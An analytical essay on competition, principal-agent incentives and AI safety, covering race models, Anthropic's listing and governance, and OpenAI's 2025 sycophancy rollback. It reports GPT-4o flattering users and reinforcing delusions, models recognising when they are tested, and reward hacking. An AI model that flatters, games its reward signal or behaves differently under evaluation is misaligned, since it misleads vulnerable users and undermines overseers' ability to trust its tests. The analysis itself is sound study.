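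Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expects one firm's restraint to achieve less. Gan models three labs as AI progresses from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing the best human scientists. Racing labs take 18 months to get through this period. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

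These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of competition to the level that would make labs race that fast. The calculation estimates how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it cannot show that real labs are in one.

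Firms may sometimes hold back without any promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, they race. When it is high, each keeps to the pace of safety research to protect its own future profits. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

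Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and by 5% if both moved only as fast as safety research. If getting ahead of that research brings a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better under joint restraint once the risk exceeds about 5% a year. They may still race, because each could gain by pulling ahead while the other held back.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. A firm that keeps a new model internal for months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar problem in a theoretical model where a firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm learns late that the other has stopped, both continue to a more dangerous point.

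In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that companies may have selfish reasons for wanting industry-wide rules, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of the proposal who warned that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits.

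### When competition raises spending on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about competition among operators. It considers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

In the model, one developer supplies an AI system to several competing travel agencies. The developer first decides how much safety training to give the system and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. When a chatbot causes an accident, the agency using it suffers a damaged reputation or a fine.

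An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The sales it takes benefit the agency but don't add to the industry's total, so competing agencies spend more on safety than they would if they jointly chose the most profitable level.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). It assumes that doubling safety training halves the avoidable cost of accidents, and that the developer does so little training that the agencies add their own. The most profitable joint level for two agencies is set to 100.

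| Number of agencies | Safety training behind each agency's chatbot | Most profitable joint level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 115 | 100 |
| 5 | 95 | 63 |

Safety training exceeds the joint level by about half with five agencies, compared with 15% with two. Yet each chatbot receives less training than with two agencies, because each agency has fewer sales over which to recover the cost. So competition among a fixed number of operators raises safety spending, but adding operators can lower it. If there are very many operators, the developer may do the training itself, since a single round serves them all.

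The developer may still do too little safety training, because it pays the whole cost while the agencies keep part of the benefit when they negotiate their fees. Suppose training that costs 60 would save the agencies 100 in total, and the developer could recover half of this through higher fees. The developer would lose 10, although the industry would gain 40. The agencies would be willing to cover its loss together, but each of them negotiates separately.

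Spending above the joint level is not necessarily excessive for society either, because Tsoy's main measures of profit and welfare leave out the harm accidents do to customers.

### Why the conclusions differ

In Tsoy's model, operators pay for their own accidents and gain nothing from being first, so spending on safety gives them an advantage over competitors. In the AGI race, a catastrophe hits every firm and the first to finish wins the prize, so a firm that spends on safety protects its rivals as much as itself and slows itself down. Choi and colleagues' model combines features of both, since each firm pays for its own unsafe product but can gain a lasting advantage by releasing early.

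Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so the results are compatible. The same developer might respond to competition by working harder to prevent embarrassing answers, which customers notice and blame on it, while neglecting rare disasters that would mostly harm others.

### From release dates to filters

None of these models includes a filter whose strictness the developer can adjust. Tsoy's model comes closest because it deals with safety spending directly, but it assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful. That assumption fits a developer that pays for a better classifier, but not one adjusting the strictness of its existing classifier, because reducing misses then increases false positives.

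Loosening a filter is like an early release in Choi and colleagues' model. It can attract customers immediately, but the developer finds out only afterwards how much harm it causes. Competition would favour loosening early if customers who left because of refused requests rarely came back.

But a developer can change a filter's threshold far faster than it can build a model. If a competitor loosened its filter and began to win customers, the developer could loosen its own within days, before losing many of them. Loosening first would then bring little advantage, and a cautious developer could wait to see what happened to its rival. It would see only the harms that became public, though, so it might wrongly conclude that the looser filter was safe.

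Developers also divide resources between everyday safeguards and other work, much as they do between safety and speed in the AGI race. Classifiers use computing power that could serve customers, and people who investigate misuse could be working on new features. A company under pressure from rivals could cut back on both without announcing any change to its safeguards.

### Evidence from the industry

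Bengio and colleagues write that firms investing heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", for example by losing market share while they delay a model for further tests. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long term.

Developers sometimes tighten safeguards despite competition. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year.

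However, the companies that added safeguards still released their models. Extra filters may have been a small sacrifice compared with a long delay, which is what most of the race models are about. These companies' decisions are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if safety required it to wait while a rival launched.

In a February 2026 resignation letter quoted by Choi and colleagues, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This suggests that such pressure exists even at a company known for emphasizing safety. In the quoted passage, Sharma does not say whether it came from competitors, investors or something else.

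A more direct test would be whether a developer tested its models for less time or set looser filters when a rival's launch was close. Outsiders can rarely check this because developers keep many of their internal test results private.

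## Whose interests does a developer serve when it sets a safeguard?

A developer that keeps its test results private leaves its rivals guessing, but also customers, shareholders, employees and governments. These groups all rely on the developer to choose its safeguards well, and few of them can check whether it does. Economists would call them principals and the developer their shared agent. They want different things from it, and some have far more power over it than others.

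### The developer's principals

| Principal | What it wants from a safeguard | What it can observe | How it rewards or punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Few refusals, and protection from harmful answers | Their own conversations | Subscribing, cancelling, complaining in public |
| Operators | Predictable behaviour, and no scandal in their own product | Refusals and errors among their own customers | Spending more, or moving to another model |
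| Investors | Growth, without a disaster that ends it | Revenue, launches, published incidents and risk warnings | Buying or selling shares, supplying new money, voting |
| Board | A sound business that keeps its promises and obeys the law | Internal reports, mostly from management | Appointing, paying and dismissing executives |
| Staff | Work they can defend, and shares that hold their value | Their own part of the system, in detail | Objecting, resigning, speaking out |
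| Regulators | Less harm to the public | Required documents, reported incidents, and test results where they have access | Fines, orders and restrictions |

Members of the same group can also disagree. A company running a tutoring app for children may want stricter filters than the developer's standard ones, while a company looking for security holes in clients' networks wants looser ones. Governments can also make conflicting demands. Separate settings for different customers resolve some of these conflicts, but the developer still has to fund all its testing from one budget.

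A principal's influence depends partly on how much it can take away from the developer. Anthropic's prospectus for its first public sale of shares, in November 2026, describes its relationships with principals in unusual detail. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), two customers supplied nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion, an average of more than $500 million each. Neither had a long-term contract. There is no sign that either asked for weaker safeguards, but a developer in this position would think hard before adding a filter that disrupted their work.

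Staff usually know more about the safeguards than any other group in the table, but they are also increasingly investors. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the share sale made thousands of Anthropic employees millionaires. An employee who publicises a weak safeguard may now reduce their own wealth.

### Who pays for a misuse safeguard

A misuse safeguard, such as a filter on questions about weapons, protects people who have no contract with the developer and who will probably never learn that it helped them. The paying user puts up with the refusals and identity checks. Many other safety features, such as better brakes, protect the person who buys them. A misuse safeguard is more like a device that cleans a car's exhaust, which the owner pays for and which gives the neighbours cleaner air.

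In the earlier example of a biology filter, the looser setting unblocked about 90,000 harmless questions and let through nine additional dangerous ones. If customers valued each extra harmless answer at 10 cents, the change would be worth $9,000 to them. Society would lose overall if the nine dangerous answers did more than $1,000 of harm each on average. Customers can reward the developer for the looser setting by renewing their subscriptions, but the potential victims have no similar way to pay for the stricter one.

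A developer can't simply ask its customers how strict a safeguard should be, because a few of them are the threat it guards against. It also can't publish its filter's test results in full, as a car maker can with crash tests, because a list of the dangerous questions the filter misses would help attackers. This gives the developer a good reason for some secrecy, but secrecy can also hide careless work.

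Trusted access programmes ease the conflict between the interests of honest customers and those of outsiders. Anthropic described them to investors as a way to block misuse, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. They work only if the developer knows who its users are. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company's identity checks vary with how customers reach its models. The developer may not know who is using a model through an operator's app.

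### When usefulness is easier to measure than safety

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents could be right. A fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure one task perfectly well, because rewarding that task draws effort away from tasks that nobody can measure.

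Suppose the members of a chatbot team care about their work and, on a fixed wage, spend 10 hours a week making the chatbot more useful and 10 hours looking for dangerous answers. Their employer can measure usefulness, for example from customers' ratings, but not how well they search. It offers a bonus for usefulness. Work on either task leaves the team with less energy for the other, and for every two hours the bonus adds to work on usefulness, the team spends one hour less searching.

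| Bonus per hour of usefulness work | Hours on usefulness | Hours on safety | Net value if a safety hour is worth 6 | Net value if a safety hour is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 120 | 180 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 126 | 174 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 120 | 156 |

An hour of usefulness work is worth 6 to the employer. The net values subtract the cost of the team's extra effort, which is 6 with the smaller bonus and 24 with the larger one. When the employer can measure usefulness exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus comes to:

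Best bonus = value of a usefulness hour − value of the safety work it displaces

Each hour spent on usefulness displaces half an hour of safety work. If an hour of safety work is worth 6, the best bonus is 6 − 3 = 3. If it is worth 12, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth more than 12, the employer would do better to penalise usefulness than to reward it. If the team dislikes risk and usefulness is measured unreliably, a positive bonus should be smaller still, because luck would affect the team's pay.

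The same reasoning explains why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to check. The bonus would encourage the builder to rush work whose quality the homeowner can't judge. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom, standardised work makes quality easier to check. If developers could measure safety better, they could reward usefulness strongly with less risk of neglecting safety.

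The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If work on one made the other easier, a bonus for usefulness would also increase safety work. Anthropic claimed something like this in its filing, describing a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that it also told investors it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Both can be true, since a more capable model may make a better classifier even while safety work competes with other work for computing power.

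Employers have remedies besides a smaller bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that employers can restrict the activities that compete for effort, or give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An AI company could require a set period of testing before every launch, or create a safety team whose pay does not depend on sales.

These remedies work less well for the company as a whole. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer decides how strongly to reward each task. A developer's main reward for usefulness is revenue from many separate customers. None of them has a reason to pay less for a useful model so that the developer will spend more time on safety. Measurable results can also influence a single launch, as when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update after favourable user ratings, despite some testers' unease.

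### What outsiders cannot see

Effort spent on testing is a hidden action, because the principal can't observe it. The agent may also have hidden information, which the principal lacks, such as how often a filter misses dangerous requests or how worried the company's researchers are.

Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research spending in Anthropic's draft prospectus. The company had said separately that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. One week can't show whether the share is rising. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort, since an expert who reads conversations for signs of trouble uses very little of it.

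Investors learn even less about miss rates. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told them that attackers might get around its classifiers and monitoring, that these systems might become outdated, and that someone might switch them off by accident. These warnings don't include how often such failures happen.

The absence of scandals is weak evidence that a filter works. Suppose one missed request in 20 leads to harm that people notice and trace to the developer. With the strict biology filter, which misses one dangerous request, there is a 95% chance that nobody notices anything. With the loose filter, which misses ten, the chance is still 60%. After a period without scandals, someone who first thought the two settings equally likely would still give the loose one a 39% chance. By contrast, users notice at once when a filter blocks a harmless question.

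Employees' views of the risk sometimes become public. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The commentator thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus is written partly to sell shares and partly to defend against future lawsuits, so it is a poor guide to what managers believe and could err in either direction.

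Even full disclosure would not tell outsiders everything they want to know, because developers don't know it all themselves. Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits what it can learn from the tests. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI models. A developer trains a model with scores that cover only some of the qualities it wants, and the trained model falls short on the rest. They argue that the gap widens as models use more tools, because tools can also go wrong in combination. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950.

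### Trusting or checking a developer

Users can sometimes check a developer's work, but this takes time or money. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this choice and defines trust as checking less often. In the model, developers deal with users over many rounds. A developer either pays extra to offer a safe product or offers an unsafe one and incurs a penalty. Some users always use the product and some never do. Others check it each time and stop using it if it proves unsafe. A fourth group starts this way but checks only occasionally once the developer has a good record. Over time, people copy the strategies that work best for others.

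In one set of simulations, a developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs it 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 and there are 10 rounds. Its average profit per round then depends on whether the user checks:

| Type of user | Safe product | Unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses it, never checks | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Checks every round | 3.5 | 0.39 |

An unsafe product earns more from users who never check whether it is safe, but after one round it loses those who do. If all users are one type or the other, safe products are more profitable as long as more than about 11% of users check, so a vigilant minority can protect everyone else. But when all products are safe, checking takes effort and brings no benefit, so each user does better to leave it to others. Once too few people check, unsafe products become profitable again.

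In simulations that began with an even mix of strategies, developers came to act safely when checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When a check reduced the payoff by 0.5, safe and unsafe periods alternated. When it reduced the payoff by 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and the users then abandoned the product.

If users no longer check at all, safety lasts only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of a safe product, which is 0.5 here. With a smaller penalty, users give up the unsafe product if it does them more harm than good, and otherwise keep using it. Even a sufficient penalty may not work if unsafe products have already driven users away, because developers then have no customers to win by spending on safety, and the market can stay that way. Bashir and colleagues conclude that lasting compliance requires both a sufficient penalty and checks that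 are not too burdensome for users.

The calculations assume that the penalty follows every use of an unsafe product. If a regulator discovered only one case in five, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5 instead of 0.5 to have the same effect. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out incidents that only some people can see and represents regulators only as a penalty.

The model fits misuse safeguards least well. It treats an unsafe product as never better for the user than a safe one, but an honest customer may well prefer a chatbot with a looser weapons filter. That customer has little reason to check how many attackers get through, and no easy way to do so. Someone else, such as a regulator, journalist or independent tester, has to check on behalf of outsiders. According to thezvi, Anthropic intends to accept evaluators who work inside the company. They could examine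 how often safeguards miss attacks without publishing anything useful to attackers, though their value would depend on what they were free to see and report.

### Is the developer really the public's agent?

An agent in the everyday sense, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, has agreed to act for someone. The public never hired an AI company and can't dismiss it. Members of the public also disagree about what they want from a safeguard. Calling the company the public's agent may therefore suggest a duty that the company never accepted and that the law may not impose.

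Economists define a principal-agent relationship broadly. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) includes the case of a state that relies on an industry's firms to serve social goals. The analysis requires only that one party depends on another's choices, that their interests differ and that the dependent party can't see everything the other does. A pensioner who might receive a fraudulent email depends on an AI developer in this way, with or without a contract.

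The framework also predicts that safeguards will be weakest where failures are hard to notice, hard to trace to the developer and harmful mainly to people who aren't its customers. A chatbot insulting shoppers is a failure with none of these features, so the developer will probably fix it quickly, whereas a filter letting through a few more questions about weapons may have all of them. The framework doesn't cover what a developer owes to people who aren't its customers, which is a question for law and ethics.

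Stocker and Lehr also discuss "shadow principals", such as advertisers or model providers, whose interests an AI system may serve without the user's knowledge. Similarly, when a chatbot declines a request, the user usually can't tell whether the refusal protects them, a stranger or the company's reputation.

However, the framework can mislead about motives. It is usually used to study agents who neglect what their principals want, but the leaders of an AI company may care more about catastrophic risks than their customers and shareholders do. Outsiders then benefit when the leaders are free of pressure from their principals, and some developers have designed their corporate structures with this in mind.

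### Public-benefit duties and voting control

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its board must balance several interests. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists these as shareholders' financial returns, "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", and the company's stated public purpose. The board must therefore consider outsiders, but they have no vote, and the duty to balance interests does not determine which should prevail when a safeguard reduces sales.

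The voting rules matter more for day-to-day pressure. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. They decide by majority how to vote, so four of them can determine the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the board. Anthropic designed it to have trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace the directors who oversee him.

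Under these rules, outside shareholders can't vote out the leadership for delaying a launch or keeping a strict filter. Anthropic warned them that it might delay or abandon business opportunities for its public purpose. But the trustees don't run the company, so they can act on a weak safeguard only if someone tells them about it. Thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

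The founders also have a financial interest in the company's success. Each held more than 241 million ordinary shares, including some options, worth over $23 billion at the first day's closing price. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, but each would still have equity worth billions of dollars.

Shielding leaders from shareholders helps safety only when the leaders want more of it than the shareholders do. The Straits Times describes the opposite case at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety.

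### Investor pressure around a share listing

Commentators expected a stock market listing to test Anthropic's priorities. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit duty might lead some investors to value its shares less. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earned from its most capable models. On this view, investors see a safeguard partly as a limit on revenue, although Morningstar also listed legal liability and lost customer trust among the consequences of failure.

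Anthropic raised $81.3 billion despite its unusual structure, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on 19 November, even though the wider market fell that day. The price can't show how much investors would have paid for the same company without that structure.

Investors who can't win a vote can still sell their shares, which can push the price down. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the wealth of staff whom rivals want to hire. Anthropic also has large fixed bills, including commitments to buy computing power that Thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, and the company warned that slow growth could leave it short of cash. A filter that drives customers away would therefore hurt Anthropic's finances more than those of a company that could cut its costs as quickly as its revenue fell.

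The listing also made it easier for Anthropic to be cautious. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and expected another $79 billion from the share sale. The total is about a quarter of its computing commitments, enough to absorb a delayed launch but not a long period of weak growth.

Companies' conduct before the listing gives mixed evidence. Ten days after Amodei's September call for slower development, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. The company told investors in its filing that new models drive its revenue and that a steady succession of them is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Thezvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. The release did not contradict Amodei's call, which was for coordinated restraint, but it does suggest that the company's structure had not freed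 it from competitive pressure.

By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled that month that the company would not go ahead with a listing while safety risks were mounting, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI had confidentially filed for the listing in June. In the same week, it held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations. Axios had judged Anthropic's public-benefit duty to be a stronger commitment than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, yet OpenAI was the company that withheld a model. The two companies' models may have differed in how dangerous they were, so this comparison is weak evidence about the two structures.

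On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure and would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make that promise easier to keep. Shareholders and the public would have clearer evidence that Anthropic was keeping the promise if it delayed a profitable model and let independent evaluators confirm the reason.

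## What happens when a safer chatbot is less popular?

Several times in 2025, OpenAI had to choose between a version of ChatGPT that people liked using and one that was safer for its most vulnerable users. The company published explanations and test results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their accounts are most useful for understanding what OpenAI measured and why it acted, which the company's own posts cover in little detail.

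### How OpenAI reviewed an update

In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small changes that staff had first tested separately. OpenAI described the checks that a candidate then went through:

| Check | What it covered | Power over a launch in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Low scorers dropped out |
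| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | Whether the model's manner seemed right to experienced staff | Advice only |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Could block a launch |
| Small trial on users (A/B test) | Ratings, preferences and usage, compared with the existing version | Good results favoured a launch |

The safety tests for deception and invented facts mostly tracked progress and seldom blocked anything. No check measured flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI staff were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the review.

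A small trial is also a poor way to find rare harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A trial of 100,000 people would include about 70 of them. If a new version harmed one in ten of those users, that would be only seven people, and they might well give it a thumbs-up. A one-point rise in the share of users who came back the next day would be obvious in the same trial. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding only measurable work applies almost directly.

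### The update of April 2025

Engineers made many candidates for the April update and tested a handful on users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had tracked usage closely since early 2023, a practice that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled as controversial at first. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things a trial measures, but reports only that the users who tried the update liked it.

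The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's version makes the managers' decision look more excusable, because they can overrule a vague unease more easily than a named defect.

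OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

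OpenAI reversed the release after only four days, but the episode is weak support for releasing early and correcting later. OpenAI found the fault because the flattery was absurd enough to annoy people who were in no danger from it. A milder version might have done more harm while drawing fewer complaints.

OpenAI could act without an outcry when it had a tool that detected the problem. In June 2025, it reverted an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

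### How users' ratings came to favour flattery

The update went wrong during reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The signals cover accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer, among other things, and their relative weights determine what the model learns.

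Suppose someone shows the model a weak business plan, and it can reply frankly or with flattery. The main reward gives the frank reply 8 points and the flattering one 6. A second signal, which predicts users' thumbs-up, gives them 5 and 9. These scores are invented, but they show how a modest change in weights can reverse the result:

| Weight on thumbs-up signal | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
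|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | Frankness |
| 25% | 7.25 | 6.75 | Frankness |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattery |

The switch happens at a weight of one third. It can happen even if nobody wants a flattering chatbot, and a small test at a weight of 25% would not reveal it.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries more simply attribute the problem to OpenAI putting too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

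In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI was late to do some of this, as Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### The version that OpenAI restored

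OpenAI replaced HH with a late-March update known internally as GG, which was also too flattering. Sam Altman wrote at the time that the "last couple of" updates, including GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

Each update combines several changes, so a developer can't revert the personality and keep the rest without training a new model. In Choi and colleagues' model, the option to withdraw makes early release attractive. That option is less useful when the last good version is several updates back. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until August.

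There had been signs of trouble as early as March, when Altman and other executives received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. That month OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published research that included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may chat more.

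Safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and loosely designed, and the idea lapsed for months. OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. A company can learn from use only about the harms it looks for, so OpenAI depended on emails, complaints and the press to learn about self-harm and distress. The New York Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

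### GPT-5 was safer, and users found it cold

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. It validated users less and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

Outside researchers also found an improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, compared the two models in October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the newspaper that GPT-5 was better at detecting problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT lab found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

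An update on 3 October trained GPT-5 further to recognise distress. OpenAI published measurements later that month:

| Area | Users showing possible signs in a week | Undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o | Passed hard test, August GPT-5 | Passed hard test, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% fewer | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% fewer | 77% | 91% |
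| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 42% fewer | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was 1.2 million. Clinicians made the comparison with GPT-4o, and an automated system scored the hard tests.

The improvement in daily use was probably smaller than the jump from 27% to 92%. OpenAI built its new tests for psychosis, mania and emotional reliance around cases its models were not yet handling well, so the older model was bound to score badly. The comparison by clinicians is better evidence, although the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of answers.

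After the #keep4o protests, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o to the menu for all paying users by 12 August, five days after GPT-5's launch. On 15 August it made GPT-5 warmer, adding small remarks such as "Good question", because users had found it too reserved. OpenAI was now testing internally for sycophancy, a fault it had missed in April, and its *ChatGPT release notes* report no increase compared with GPT-5's previous personality.

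Restoring GPT-4o was the riskier concession, because that model handled distress worse. Paying users had been able to choose it for about six weeks when OpenAI began testing a partial remedy in late September, a system that moves sensitive messages to a safer model. Turley said that the switch is temporary and applies message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

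### The promise to relax, and the Code Orange memo

On 14 October Altman announced that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again*, 2025). He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). The plan included erotica for verified adults.

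Inside the company, Turley declared a "Code Orange" the same month in a message to all staff. Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. The newspaper dates the message only to October, so it may have come before or after Altman's post.

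Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) argues that the fixes for GPT-4o's flattery had reduced engagement, and that OpenAI spent the following months trying to win it back without the old harms. It reports that ChatGPT's usage had levelled off since the summer, while Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. In early December Altman raised the alarm to "code red" and delayed work on advertising and other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT. The column discloses that its writer's partner works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

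OpenAI denies that it pursues usage for its own sake. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the New York Times that the company watches whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". People often do return to a chatbot because it is useful, but HH also brought people back.

### Did usage goals or better detection drive the loosening?

Altman's explanation is plausible in principle. Like a better classifier, a better detector of distress would let OpenAI be careful with fewer people.

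Suppose that 70 of 100,000 users are in crisis, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 56 people correctly and about 100 by mistake. OpenAI could treat about 156 people cautiously instead of all 100,000, and nearly everyone would get a more enjoyable chatbot. But the detector would miss 14 people in crisis, who would also get the less cautious chatbot. Across 800 million users, it would miss 112,000 people a week.

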